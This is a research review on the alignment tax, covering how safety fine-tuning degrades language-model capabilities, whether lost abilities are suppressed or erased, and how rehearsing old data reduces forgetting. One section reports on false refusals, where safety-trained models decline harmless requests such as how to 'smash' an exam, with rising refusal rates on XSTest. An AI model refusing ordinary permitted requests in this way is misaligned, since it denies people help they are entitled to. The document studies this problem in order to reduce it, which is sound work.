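The researchers tested some of the differences between reinforcement learning and supervised training by removing them. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for diverging from the original model, but forgetting stayed about the same without it, except when Llama models learned instruction following. A simpler algorithm learned less on most of the tasks but also forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, behaved much like full reinforcement learning. Both groups concluded that the difference in forgetting came from the source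 of the training text.

The amount lost also depends on whether the training text is regenerated as the model changes. When Chen and colleagues generated all the answers from the original model before training, forgetting was still severe, with Llama 3.2 1B losing 34.6 points on other tasks after training on MMLU. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting to little or none. This partly conflicts with Xie and colleagues' results on reasoning models, where rewording the refusals once before training removed much of the damage. The two studies used different tasks, models and settings, so it's unclear how much a one-time rewording would help in another safety run.

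On-policy training doesn't guarantee a low alignment tax. InstructGPT's RLHF stage trained on the model's own answers, but performance on reading comprehension and translation still fell substantially. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was very far from anything the model already did. Refusing a request that the model nearly always answers may be such a case.

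### The learning rate

The same data can do very different amounts of damage at different learning rates. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, proved a limit on the damage from one step of plain gradient descent:

rise in old loss ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the model's current loss on the batch of new examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. A high loss allows a large gradient, which moves the weights far when the learning rate is also high. For small steps the first term dominates, so a batch with four times the loss allows twice the damage.

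This suggested lowering the learning rate when the loss is high and raising it as the loss falls. The researchers tried this while teaching two models facts about invented authors. The table shows accuracy on the new facts, followed by the change in points on four general benchmarks:

| Model | Learning rate | New facts | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | IFEval | MMLU | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
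| Qwen3 4B | Standard | 83.5 | −7.3 | −2.0 | −9.4 | −19.6 | −9.6 |
| | Low | 65.8 | −3.8 | −2.2 | +3.1 | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| | Adjusted to the loss | 83.3 | −0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 83.3 | −10.4 | −0.3 | −21.7 | −3.6 | −9.0 |
| | Low | 69.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 | −6.2 | +0.9 | −1.4 |
| | Adjusted to the loss | 84.3 | −4.2 | +2.2 | 0.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 |

For each model, any overlap measured before training would be the same in all three rows, but the average loss still varied by eight to ten points. The model learned the new facts roughly equally well in two of the rows.

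With the standard learning rate, the two models lost nearly the same amount on average. But Qwen lost 19.6 points on MMLU and 9.4 on instruction following, while Llama lost 3.6 and 21.7. Prashant and colleagues' limit could not have predicted this difference, because it covers the worst case for any previously learned example, so it is the same for every capability.

The starting loss on the safety examples is still worth recording. Measuring it takes one pass through the data and no training, and it would probably have been lower for refusals in the model's own wording. But the formula gives an upper limit, so a high starting loss shows only that large damage is possible.

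### Scaling laws for forgetting

Researchers had earlier tried to forecast total forgetting from the size of the training run, as they do for the loss in pretraining. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA on either general instructions or recent news articles. The measure of forgetting was how badly the trained model predicted the original model's own choices on encyclopedia text. It rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data fell. For the instruction data, the line was:

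forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × loss on the new data

Each further 0.1 reduction in loss on the new data added about 0.17 to forgetting. R² was 0.945 for the instruction data and 0.974 for the news data. At a given loss on the new data, the number of weights adjusted in training made little difference to forgetting.

That line requires the final training loss, which a team doesn't know in advance. Kalajdzievski also fitted a power law that uses only the number of trainable weights and training steps, both of which the team chooses. Its R² was slightly higher, at 0.960 and 0.977. But both formulas have different constants for each dataset, and Kalajdzievski fitted them to 260-step runs on the same dataset. A team with a new safety dataset would need trial runs to find the constants.

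Later work extended these laws. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) covers training that changes all the weights. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) gives a law that it credits to Bethune and colleagues, in which the rise in the original pretraining loss depends on the number of fine-tuning tokens D and the number of parameters N:

rise in pretraining loss = A × Dᵝ / Nᵅ + E

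The constants A, α, β and E again depend on the model and the data. According to this law, more training data causes more forgetting, and larger models forget less. But a larger model may not forget less than a smaller one that has learned the new task equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions, and all three lost about the same amount of old performance for a given gain on the new task.

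None of these laws covers individual capabilities, and Kalajdzievski's own tests show that a single forgetting score can't correctly rank two fine-tuned models on both science reasoning and refusals. Training on news substantially lowered accuracy on science reasoning questions, while training on instructions barely changed it. But training on instructions reduced refusals more. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, the news model 24 and the instruction model 16.

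### Short pilot runs

A team can also start the training, stop early and forecast the rest. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, tested this with more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen 2.5 7B, using many datasets and settings. For each run they recorded 14 features of the dataset, such as its size, its repetitiveness and how surprising the text is to a language model. They added ten features from a pilot of 100 steps, including how steadily the loss fell and how large the gradients were. A model built from decision trees then learned to predict the final MMLU score. On 370 runs that they had held back, the results were:

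| Basis of the forecast | Typical error (points) | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the pilot's loss in a straight line | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Pilot features only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Results from smaller models | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| Dataset and pilot features together | 1.47 | 95.1% |

Luo and colleagues call this predicting whether fine-tuning will succeed, but it is also close to forecasting capability loss. Only 2.9% of the held-out runs scored above 70% on MMLU, while other researchers measured the same model at 70.4% and 73.5% before training, so most of these runs apparently made it worse.

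The error, typically 1.5 points, is small compared with the range of scores in this collection, where some runs did very badly, but not compared with typical losses from safety training. In Sun and colleagues' six runs, MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 4.9 points. A forecast with this error could identify the worst of those runs but would not reliably separate the others.

Training the forecaster also requires many completed runs on the same base model. With about 400 runs on Llama 3 8B, the typical error rose to 5.0 points. When the researchers retrained it to predict TruthfulQA scores on the original model, the error was 2.2 points, so a team could in principle train one forecaster for each capability. Together, these forecasters would rank capabilities by expected loss, which measures of total movement can't do. But this approach would need hundreds of past runs scored on every benchmark, ideally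 including safety training runs, and it couldn't anticipate damage that appears only after the pilot ends.

### What a forecaster can know in advance

These quantities differ in when they become available and in whether they give each capability its own forecast:

| Quantity | When a team can know it | Does it differ between capabilities in one run? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, number of steps and trainable weights | Before training | No |
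| Starting loss on the safety data, and current refusal rate | Before training | No |
| Whether the model itself writes the training text | Before training | No |
| Luo and colleagues' forecast | After 100 steps | Yes, with a separate forecaster for each |
| Divergence, weight change and final training loss | During or after training | No |
| Su and Zhang's a and R | After a full reference run | Yes, for each fact |

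Overlap measured before training gives each capability its own value, but that value doesn't depend on the learning rate or training method the team then chooses. An obvious way to combine the two measures is to multiply each capability's overlap by how far training will move the model.

Sun and colleagues' scores for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that DPO changed the direction in which the model moved as well as the distance. If DPO had only moved the model further in the same direction as supervised training, every loss should have grown by about the same factor. Instead, the loss under DPO was 2.6 times as large as under supervised training on instruction following, 3.0 times on misleading text and 4.5 times on MMLU, and a gain of 1.3 points on HHH became a loss of 8.7. Even a perfect forecast of how much further DPO would move the model would have missed that reversal.

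## Is a degraded capability erased or only suppressed?

When a capability disappears from a model's answers, it is often only suppressed at first. The representations behind it remain, and brief retraining can restore it. In some experiments, training that ran long enough or used a high enough learning rate erased the capability. Representational overlap measured before training could help predict suppression but is a poor predictor of erasure. Researchers have mostly studied artificial tasks and deliberate unlearning, so we don't know how much of the alignment tax is suppression.

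### Why a score can fall while the representation stays

A model's answer depends on its hidden representation of the question and on how the last layers turn that representation into words. Training can change how the last layers do this without changing the representation. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and assigns "Paris" a logit of 5 and "Sorry" a logit of 2. If these are the only options, it answers "Paris" 95% of the time. Refusal training then raises the logit of "Sorry" to 6. The model now answers "Paris" only 27% of the time, although its representation of the question and the logit of "Paris" are unchanged.

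A forecaster looking at how much the model's representation of geography would change would expect no loss here, and would be wrong about the score. A forecaster who predicted the score correctly could still be wrong to conclude that training had damaged the representation. The difference matters in practice because a few examples may restore a suppressed capability, whereas the model has to relearn an erased one. Hetherington and Seidenberg's relearning measure from 1989 was an early attempt to distinguish suppression from erasure.

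### Fast suppression and slow erasure

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, observed both kinds of loss in the same networks. They trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, on sequences from an artificial grammar. In this grammar, a top symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on for four levels, producing a sequence of 16 symbols. In the main version, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, much as different sentences can express the same meaning.

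They then fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only three of the six expansions, and tracked three things:

1. How often the network still produced the removed expansions.
2. Whether it still represented a removed expansion in the same way as a permitted one with the same meaning.
3. Whether it could still use a passage containing removed expansions to predict a permitted continuation.

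The share of removed expansions in the network's output fell quickly from one half to almost zero. The representations stayed nearly identical and the predictions stayed good for orders of magnitude more training steps, then both got worse at about the same time.

Suppression reached the lowest level of the grammar first and the top level last:

time until suppression ∝ (expansions kept)^(level/2)

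With three expansions kept, losses at each level took about 1.7 times as long to appear as those at the level below. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the initial training signal, which is the difference between the old and new probabilities of the next symbol. Removing a high-level expansion changes those probabilities less, so the signal is weaker. However, a first-order approximation of the network around its starting weights gave the right timing only for the lowest level and was too slow for the others, so a first-order forecast would have predicted most of the losses too late.

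### Signal and accumulated noise

The two kinds of loss also depended differently on the learning rate η:

time until suppression ∝ 1/η

time until erasure ∝ 1/η²

The optimizer, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step. If successive changes point the same way, the weights move about η × t in t steps. If the changes point in random directions, they mostly cancel out and the weights move about η × √t. So the scalings suggest that a steady signal causes suppression and accumulated noise causes erasure.

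Suppose each step has size 1 and either kind of loss requires a movement of 100. The steady signal moves that far in 100 steps, and the noise takes about 10,000. If we halve the step size, the signal takes 200 steps and the noise about 40,000. Quadrupling the learning rate and training for a quarter as many steps produces the same steady movement but twice as much random drift.

Luo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the loss so that it stopped pushing down options that were already very unlikely. Suppression levelled off, but the representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before. They also tried pulling the weights back towards their original values during training. The network stopped producing the removed expansions just as quickly, but a strong enough pull preserved their representations for the whole run. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights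 towards zero, made erasure come sooner when it was strong.

Another version of the experiment used real text. A transformer with 34 million parameters trained first on documents that switched randomly between English and French, then on English alone. It almost stopped writing French long before step 100 of the English-only training, but its representations of French sentences began to deteriorate only after about step 100. If mixed-language training resumed before that point, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps of English, it relearned French almost as slowly as a model trained only on English. An English–Turkish version gave similar results.

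The gap was much shorter here than in the artificial grammar, and 100 steps is a short training run, so we can't assume that safety fine-tuning usually ends before erasure begins. The number of steps won't carry over directly to larger models with other settings. In tests on two Qwen coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the gap appeared only in some cases.

Safety fine-tuning also differs from these experiments in what it teaches. Luo and colleagues removed options without adding any, so their training directly discouraged the behaviour they tracked. Refusal training adds a new behaviour, and its data may not include mathematics or translation.

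### Recovery after a collapse

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, showed that a collapsed score can be misleading. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

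To find out what remained, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at various points, trained each for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half was nearly 100% for the copy taken 150 steps into the second task and 96% for the copy taken at the end. The people were invented, so the model could hardly have worked out the missing answers from the practice questions. It had kept the facts but lost the ability to produce them when asked, which the paper calls spurious forgetting.

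At the start of the second task, the two tasks' gradients pointed in opposite directions. Gradient overlap would therefore have correctly predicted that the score would fall, even though almost none of the knowledge was lost.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) suggests that fine-tuning often leaves an existing capability intact and adds a small "wrapper" that changes its output. In one task, a network that could count one letter had to learn to count another. In the training data, the second count always exceeded the first by a fixed number, so the network could get the right answer by adding that number to its old count. In small networks like this, removing a few weights or neurons often restored the original capability, and so did brief retraining.

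Jain and colleagues note that Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan reached the similar conclusion that fine-tuning is unlikely to change a model's underlying capabilities. Luo and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues' 2024 paper among the evidence that suppressed capabilities can return under different prompts or remain recoverable from hidden representations.

Some losses are much harder to reverse. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They sent Yi 6B, an open language model, 100 removal requests in a row, and then briefly retrained it on the removed material:

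| Learning rate | Accuracy before | After unlearning | After retraining | Shift in representations before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9% | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9% | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 |

The last column measures how far the average activations moved along the original model's two main directions. A team could have used the size of this shift, but not the scores after unlearning, to tell which losses it could reverse. Researchers can measure the shift only after the damage, so it cannot forecast the loss. Unlearning also targets knowledge deliberately, so the third row probably overstates the effect of ordinary safety training.

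### False refusals

Safety training can suppress knowledge simply by making a model decline to answer. On most benchmarks, a refusal counts as a wrong answer:

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those answers

A model answers every question on a test and gets 70% right. If it then declines 15% of the questions at random and still gets 70% of the rest right, its score drops to 59.5%, even though it has lost no knowledge.

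In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace false refusals to repetitive safety data. In one such refusal, a model declined a request about how to "smash" an exam. Among the answers in three safety datasets, 5 to 15% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 21% in general training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures with different shares of safety examples. False refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the mixture, and to 97% when it made up all of it.

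As the share of safety data rose, one of the main directions of the model's activations also moved away from its position without safety data. That doesn't show the shift caused the refusals, because the change in data could have caused each separately. The 63% starting rate also means many of the false refusals had some other source.

Liu and colleagues then added a training loss term based on how the activations vary. It reduced false refusals on XSTest by 35 points, while MMLU stayed at 42% and GSM8K rose from 50% to 51%. The abstract describes the term as penalizing variation concentrated in a few directions, but the published formula rewards that concentration, so it is unclear why the method worked. The result shows that false refusals can change a lot without affecting a knowledge benchmark. Liu and colleagues did not directly test whether the model still knew the answers it refused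 to give.

How much false refusals contribute to the alignment tax probably depends on the benchmark and the severity of the training. When Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in finished chat models, MMLU scores barely changed, so refusals can't have been lowering them much. But refusals or other unusable answers must explain part of the drop in the two models from Mou and colleagues whose MMLU scores fell far below chance.

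### How to tell the two apart

The easiest check is to count refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) labels each reply on benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K as a refusal or an answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) also repeats the refused questions with instructions that require an answer. Some of the new answers will be correct only by chance, especially on multiple-choice tests. This check also can't detect a model that has started giving wrong answers instead of refusing.

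**Probing** tests whether the information is present in the model's activations, regardless of what the model writes. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that simple probes could still decode much of the information that models refused to give. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model can still use the information, and the probe may rely on superficial cues. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests, but the probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A classifier that uses only the words of the prompt provides a baseline for checking whether a probe relies on such cues.

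Representations can move without losing information, so measuring how much the activations have changed can't replace a probe. Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in models derived from the originals, yet the old probes worked about as well as before.

A similarity score can also hide changes. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 safety examples and compared its activations on other safety prompts before and after. In a late layer, the cosine similarity was 0.98, but it was only 0.71 when Chopra used a sparse autoencoder to split the same activations into a small number of active features. The lower figure may exaggerate the change, because each feature switches on only above a threshold, so a small shift can turn it on or off.

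One way to test whether a capability is only suppressed is to change the prompt by rewording the question, asking for another format or adding worked examples. If this restores the right answers, the knowledge was probably there all along. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) raised accuracy on supposedly removed material more than tenfold in some cases by rephrasing questions or adding five examples. If changing the prompt doesn't restore the answers, that is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was erased. Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned networks passages containing removed expansions, and the networks almost always continued with permitted ones, even though their representations of the removed ones were intact. Xu and colleagues found that five examples did not restore knowledge that brief retraining later recovered.

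Brief relearning is the most sensitive of these tests, but it can teach the model the capability from scratch. Zheng and colleagues reduced this risk by testing on questions they had not used for retraining. Another safeguard is comparing the model with one that never had the capability, as Luo and colleagues did with their English-only model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes a similar comparison for unlearning, and finds that methods that seem to work when judged by outputs can leave representations far from those of models retrained without the data to be forgotten.

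Slow relearning doesn't prove that a capability was erased. In one run of the grammar experiment, relearning took longer and longer while a probe could still decode the representations almost perfectly. The network relearned the lowest-level expansions more slowly than an untrained network learned them, apparently because it first had to undo the suppression.

### Which kind of loss could overlap foresee?

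The measures of overlap described so far bear mainly on suppression:

| Measured before training | Suppression | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of wording or topic | Could flag harmless requests at risk of false refusal | No clear link |
| Activation overlap | Could show how far new answers might spread to other inputs, but not whether they help or harm | Shows what is shared, not whether it will change |
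| Gradient overlap | Could give the direction of early changes in a score | Misses damage from accumulated noise |
| Angle between safety and capability directions | Could give the direction of a small change, if the sign is kept | Young's theory assumes that the directions stay fixed |
| Shared components | Could show where interference is possible, but not its direction | Same limitation |

Gradient overlap is calculated from the average gradient, but Luo and colleagues attribute erasure to random variation around that average. To forecast this kind of erasure, a team would need to know the learning rate, the number of steps, the weight decay and how sensitive each representation is to random weight changes, none of which overlap between tasks measures.

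Forecasting each capability separately may also be less useful for erasure than for suppression. In the grammar experiment, suppression reached the four levels at clearly different times, but the representations at the three levels tested began to deteriorate at about the same time. If large language models behave similarly, overlap could help rank which scores will fall first, but erasure would depend more on how long and how fast the team trains.

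## Does rehearsing old material prevent the loss?

Rehearsal has prevented much of the loss in networks from the small ones of 1989 to InstructGPT, but it slows new learning and may not protect abilities that the rehearsed material doesn't exercise. Because rehearsal counteracts forgetting whatever the cause, its success is weak evidence that overlap causes the loss. Using overlap to choose what to rehearse is a better test, and this has worked in image classifiers.

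### Why interleaving works

Rehearsal adds the loss on old material to the loss that training reduces. If a share p of the training examples is old, training reduces:

mixed loss = (1 − p) × new loss + p × old loss

Each training step follows the sum of the gradients from the old and new material. At first the old material contributes almost nothing, because the network already handles it well and its gradient is close to zero. Once new learning moves the old outputs away from their targets, the error on the old material grows and its gradient starts to counteract the change.

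We can follow this in the linear layer from the earlier example. The layer already gives the right output for the old input (1, 1, 0), and has to raise its output by 1 for the new input (1, 0, 1). The table uses a learning rate of 0.25, and the interleaved version adds the old input's gradient to every step:

| Steps | New output too low by (new only) | Old output too high by (new only) | New output too low by (interleaved) | Old output too high by (interleaved) |
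|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Training on the new input alone changes the weights by (½, 0, ½), as before, while with interleaved training the change approaches (⅓, −⅓, ⅔). The second weight, which only the old input uses, falls just enough to cancel the rise in the shared first weight. The two inputs still overlap just as much, but the resulting weights work for both. A forecaster therefore needs to know what a team will rehearse as well as how much the tasks overlap.

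Rehearsal works only if one set of weights can fit both the old and new examples. If the old and new inputs were both (1, 1, 0) but the new one needed an output 1 higher, training on an equal mix would leave the layer's output halfway between the two targets, wrong by 0.5 on each. So when safety training teaches a model to refuse a request it used to answer, the team has to keep the old answer out of the rehearsal data.

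### Teaching a network about penguins

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the brain relies on interleaving. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and later replays them, so that the neocortex can learn them gradually, mixed with existing knowledge.

They illustrated the problem with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin is a bird and can fly. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly, in two ways:

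- **Focused training** presented only the penguin facts. The network learned them quickly, but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as able to swim and unable to fly.
- **Interleaved training** mixed the penguin facts with the rest of the material. The network learned them much more slowly, with very little damage to its other knowledge.

The effects of focused training fit the account based on representational overlap and agreement of errors. Performance on other birds fell sharply because the network represented them much like penguins, but their correct answers were different. Performance on fish improved slightly because the answers learned for penguins were also correct for fish.

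Removing the overlap would have made the network worse at generalizing. When the researchers taught it only that a sparrow is a bird, mixed in with the older facts, it also correctly gave the sparrow the properties that robins and canaries share, because it represented all three birds similarly.

McClelland and colleagues later trained a simpler, linear network on a new bird alone. It lost the most accuracy on other birds, less on fish and none on plants. The plants' patterns did not overlap with the new bird's, so rehearsing the plants would have been unnecessary.

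### Rehearsing without the old data

Teams that fine-tune someone else's model often don't have its original training data. Anthony Robins proposed a way around this in 1995, called pseudorehearsal:

1. Before the new training, feed random patterns of zeros and ones into the old network and record its outputs.
2. Treat each random input and its output as a training example.
3. Mix these examples with the new material and train until the network has learned the new items.

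The made-up examples sample the old network's behavior across many inputs. Keeping the network's answers to them roughly fixed limits how much its other answers can change.

Later versions used two networks to generate the examples as needed. *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (French, 1997) describes a model in which one part stores old knowledge and another learns new patterns. The storage part receives random inputs, and its outputs help to train the learning part. When the learning part has mastered both the new patterns and these made-up examples, the system copies the learning part's weights into storage. More made-up examples reflect the old knowledge better, but French warned that too many might prevent the learning part from ever settling on a solution.

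Ans and Rousset, in *Neural networks with a self-refreshing memory*, tested a similar system on arithmetic. One network learned 916 ordinary additions, then 229 additions in base eight. Another learned 916 problems in which the answer takes the larger digit in each position, so that 07 and 46 give 47, before learning the same base-eight additions. Without rehearsal, the second network, whose two tasks conflicted, forgot more. Pseudorehearsal greatly reduced the forgetting.

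Plain random inputs, however, had left a lot of interference in Ans and Rousset's earlier work. They therefore had their network also learn to reconstruct its inputs, and they passed each random input through it several times, feeding the reconstruction back in as the next input. This moved the inputs towards patterns that reflected what the network had learned. A made-up example probably protects an old item only if the network represents the two similarly, which would explain why more realistic examples worked better.

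In *Self-refreshing memory in artificial neural networks*, Ans, Rousset and colleagues found that rehearsing unordered patterns generated by a network protected the sequences it had already learned, but rehearsing made-up sequences did not, even though they imitated the old sequences more closely.

A related method works in language models, although its best evidence concerns the opposite problem of protecting safety during later training. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, stored harmful prompts together with the logits that a safety-trained model gave for them. They then fine-tuned the model on mathematics, sentiment or code while minimizing:

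loss on the new task + λ × (current logits − stored logits)²

Here λ sets how strongly training holds the model to its old outputs. Logits contain more information than a written refusal because they also record the probabilities the model assigned to the alternatives. Alssum and colleagues compared methods on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and this one, called dark experience replay, best preserved safety while keeping performance on the new task. To reduce the alignment tax, a team could store the original model's logits on general prompts instead. That would require the original model and suitable prompts, but not the original training data.

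### Rehearsing what overlaps most

If new learning mainly damages knowledge that overlaps with it, a team could measure the overlap first and rehearse accordingly. Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton (2022), in *Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning*, did this with image classifiers. In each experiment, a trained network had to learn one new class of images:

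1. They showed the network images of the new class before training on it, and averaged the activations in a late hidden layer.
2. They calculated the cosine similarity between this average and the average for each old class.
3. They rehearsed images from each old class in proportion to its similarity.

The overlap correctly identified which old classes were most at risk. The table compares networks trained on the new class alone with networks that rehearsed everything, and gives the difference in the percentage of old images they recognized correctly:

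| New class | Similar old classes | Loss on similar classes (points) | Loss on other classes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots | Sneakers and sandals | 86.9 | 80.7 |
| Cats | Other animals | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| Cars | Planes, ships and trucks | 36.9 | 2.7 |
| Trains | Other vehicles | 67.9 | 8.8 |

The boots network eventually forgot nearly everything, but it forgot sneakers and sandals sooner than trousers. In that network, overlap predicted the order of the losses better than their final size.

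*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025) offers an explanation for this kind of pattern. Networks tend to adapt existing representations to a similar task, which speeds up learning but corrupts the old knowledge. For a dissimilar task they form new representations, so they learn more slowly but forget less.

Rehearsing by similarity matched the accuracy of rehearsing everything, with far fewer images:

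| New class | Images per pass, full rehearsal | Images per pass, weighted by similarity | Reduction per pass | Reduction over the whole training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots | 54,000 | 350 | 154 times | 77 times |
| Cats | 45,000 | 2,400 | 19 times | 31 times |
| Cars | 45,000 | 2,000 | 23 times | 49 times |
| Trains | 45,500 | 1,430 | 32 times | 95 times |

Much of this saving would have been possible without measuring overlap. When Saxena and colleagues took a small sample with equal numbers from every class, the networks kept their old knowledge just as well. But they learned the new class, cats, less well because it made up a smaller share of the images. They recognized 64% of cats, compared with 79% under full rehearsal.

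The fairest test of overlap therefore keeps the number of new images fixed and changes only how the old images are divided among the classes. In the cat experiment, each pass used 2,400 images, about 720 of them cats. Dividing the rest equally gave each old class about 210 images, and the network then recognized 75.6% of the other animals. Weighting by similarity gave dogs, the most similar class, 575 images and raised the figure to 87.3%. Recognition of planes, ships and trucks stayed at about 93% with less rehearsal, so only the similar classes needed the extra images.

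Unrelated knowledge also took little rehearsal to protect. When the researchers added ten classes of handwritten digits to what the boots network had already learned, the reduction over the whole training grew from 77-fold to 163-fold. This would greatly benefit a language model, because most of its knowledge has little to do with refusing requests.

The experiments don't compare overlap with a simple baseline, though. The similarity scores closely matched which classes the network tended to confuse, so a list of its common mistakes might have worked just as well. Rehearsing by similarity still required the researchers to keep all the old images available for sampling.

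The method may also not work on language models, since measures of overlap barely predicted forgetting in Jin and Ren's experiments. The new image classes competed directly with similar old ones for the same label, while a refusal and a mathematics problem rarely compete so obviously.

### How much rehearsal do language models need?

Ouyang and colleagues used rehearsal in 2022 to reduce InstructGPT's loss of capabilities. For each RLHF batch, they calculated the gradient for predicting text from GPT-3's pretraining data, multiplied it by 27.8 and added it to the RLHF gradient. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as RLHF examples.

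Rehearsing old material reduced the losses on all the public tests that had declined, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. People liked the answers about as much as before. But the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2.

The team also tried strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model, but this lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. Rehearsal probably did better because it discourages only changes that make the model worse at predicting the old text, while the penalty discourages any change in the model's answers.

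More recent measurements suggest that much less old material can be enough. Bethune and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They replaced between 0 and 5% of the training examples with pretraining text, and extended the scaling law for forgetting to include this share, p:

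rise in pretraining loss = A × Dᵝ / ((1 + B × p) × N)ᵅ + E

As before, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens and N the number of parameters. The new constant, B, measures how effective rehearsal is. In the formula, adding pretraining text has the same effect on forgetting as enlarging the model. For scientific papers B is 544, so a model fine-tuned with 1% pretraining text forgets as little as one with 6.4 times as many parameters fine-tuned without it.

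Their published constants allow us to estimate what 1% would do for a model with 109 million parameters and 3 million fine-tuning tokens. The table leaves out E, a small constant rise of 0.05 to 0.06 that rehearsal doesn't remove:

| Fine-tuning text | Rise in pretraining loss, no rehearsal | With 1% pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.15 | 0.03 |
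| Scientific papers | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.31 | 0.01 |

Training on the mathematics exercises, which differ greatly from the pretraining text, caused the most forgetting, and rehearsal helped most there. Wikipedia is much closer to the pretraining text and caused little forgetting, probably because the models had less to learn from it.

The 1% figure is a share of the examples the model sees during training, not of the fine-tuning dataset. Small datasets repeat many times in a run, so 1% can amount to a lot of old text. At the batch size used in pretraining, the smallest model would see about 3.9 million tokens of old text in a full run of 12,000 steps, while the smallest fine-tuning dataset has 300,000 tokens. But Bethune and colleagues evaluated each model at the point in training where it did best on the new material, which could come well before the end of the run.

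A 1% share may not be enough for safety fine-tuning. The experiments used ordinary text and models much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, and they measured forgetting only as the average loss on pretraining text, not for each ability. Sun and colleagues used a far larger share, one general example for every safety example, when they compared rehearsal with gradient projection.

### What rehearsal costs

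The most obvious drawback of rehearsal is the extra computation. InstructGPT used eight pretraining examples for every RLHF example, which added a great deal of text to process. Mixing in 1% old text adds little computation per step, but Bethune and colleagues found that models take longer to reach their best performance on the new material as the share of old text rises.

Rehearsal can also weaken the new learning. The image network recognized 93% of cats when it trained only on cats, but 79% with full rehearsal. For trains, the figure fell from nearly 100% to 70%. Some of that difference is misleading, because a network can recognize every cat by labeling every image a cat. A model that refuses every request would likewise pass any test that contains only harmful requests. Rehearsing harmless requests might slightly lower its refusal rate on harmful ones while making it much more useful,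 so a team would have to test both kinds before concluding that rehearsal had weakened safety.

In Bethune and colleagues' experiments, rehearsing a small share of pretraining text barely affected performance on the new material. When there was little new data, it sometimes improved that performance by reducing overfitting. Too much pretraining text made it worse again.

Ouyang and colleagues warned that rehearsing pretraining data could make undesirable behaviour more likely if the data contained examples of it, and they suggested filtering out toxic text. Filtering would reduce the direct conflict with safety training, but it could also remove text that supports some legitimate abilities, such as medical or historical knowledge.

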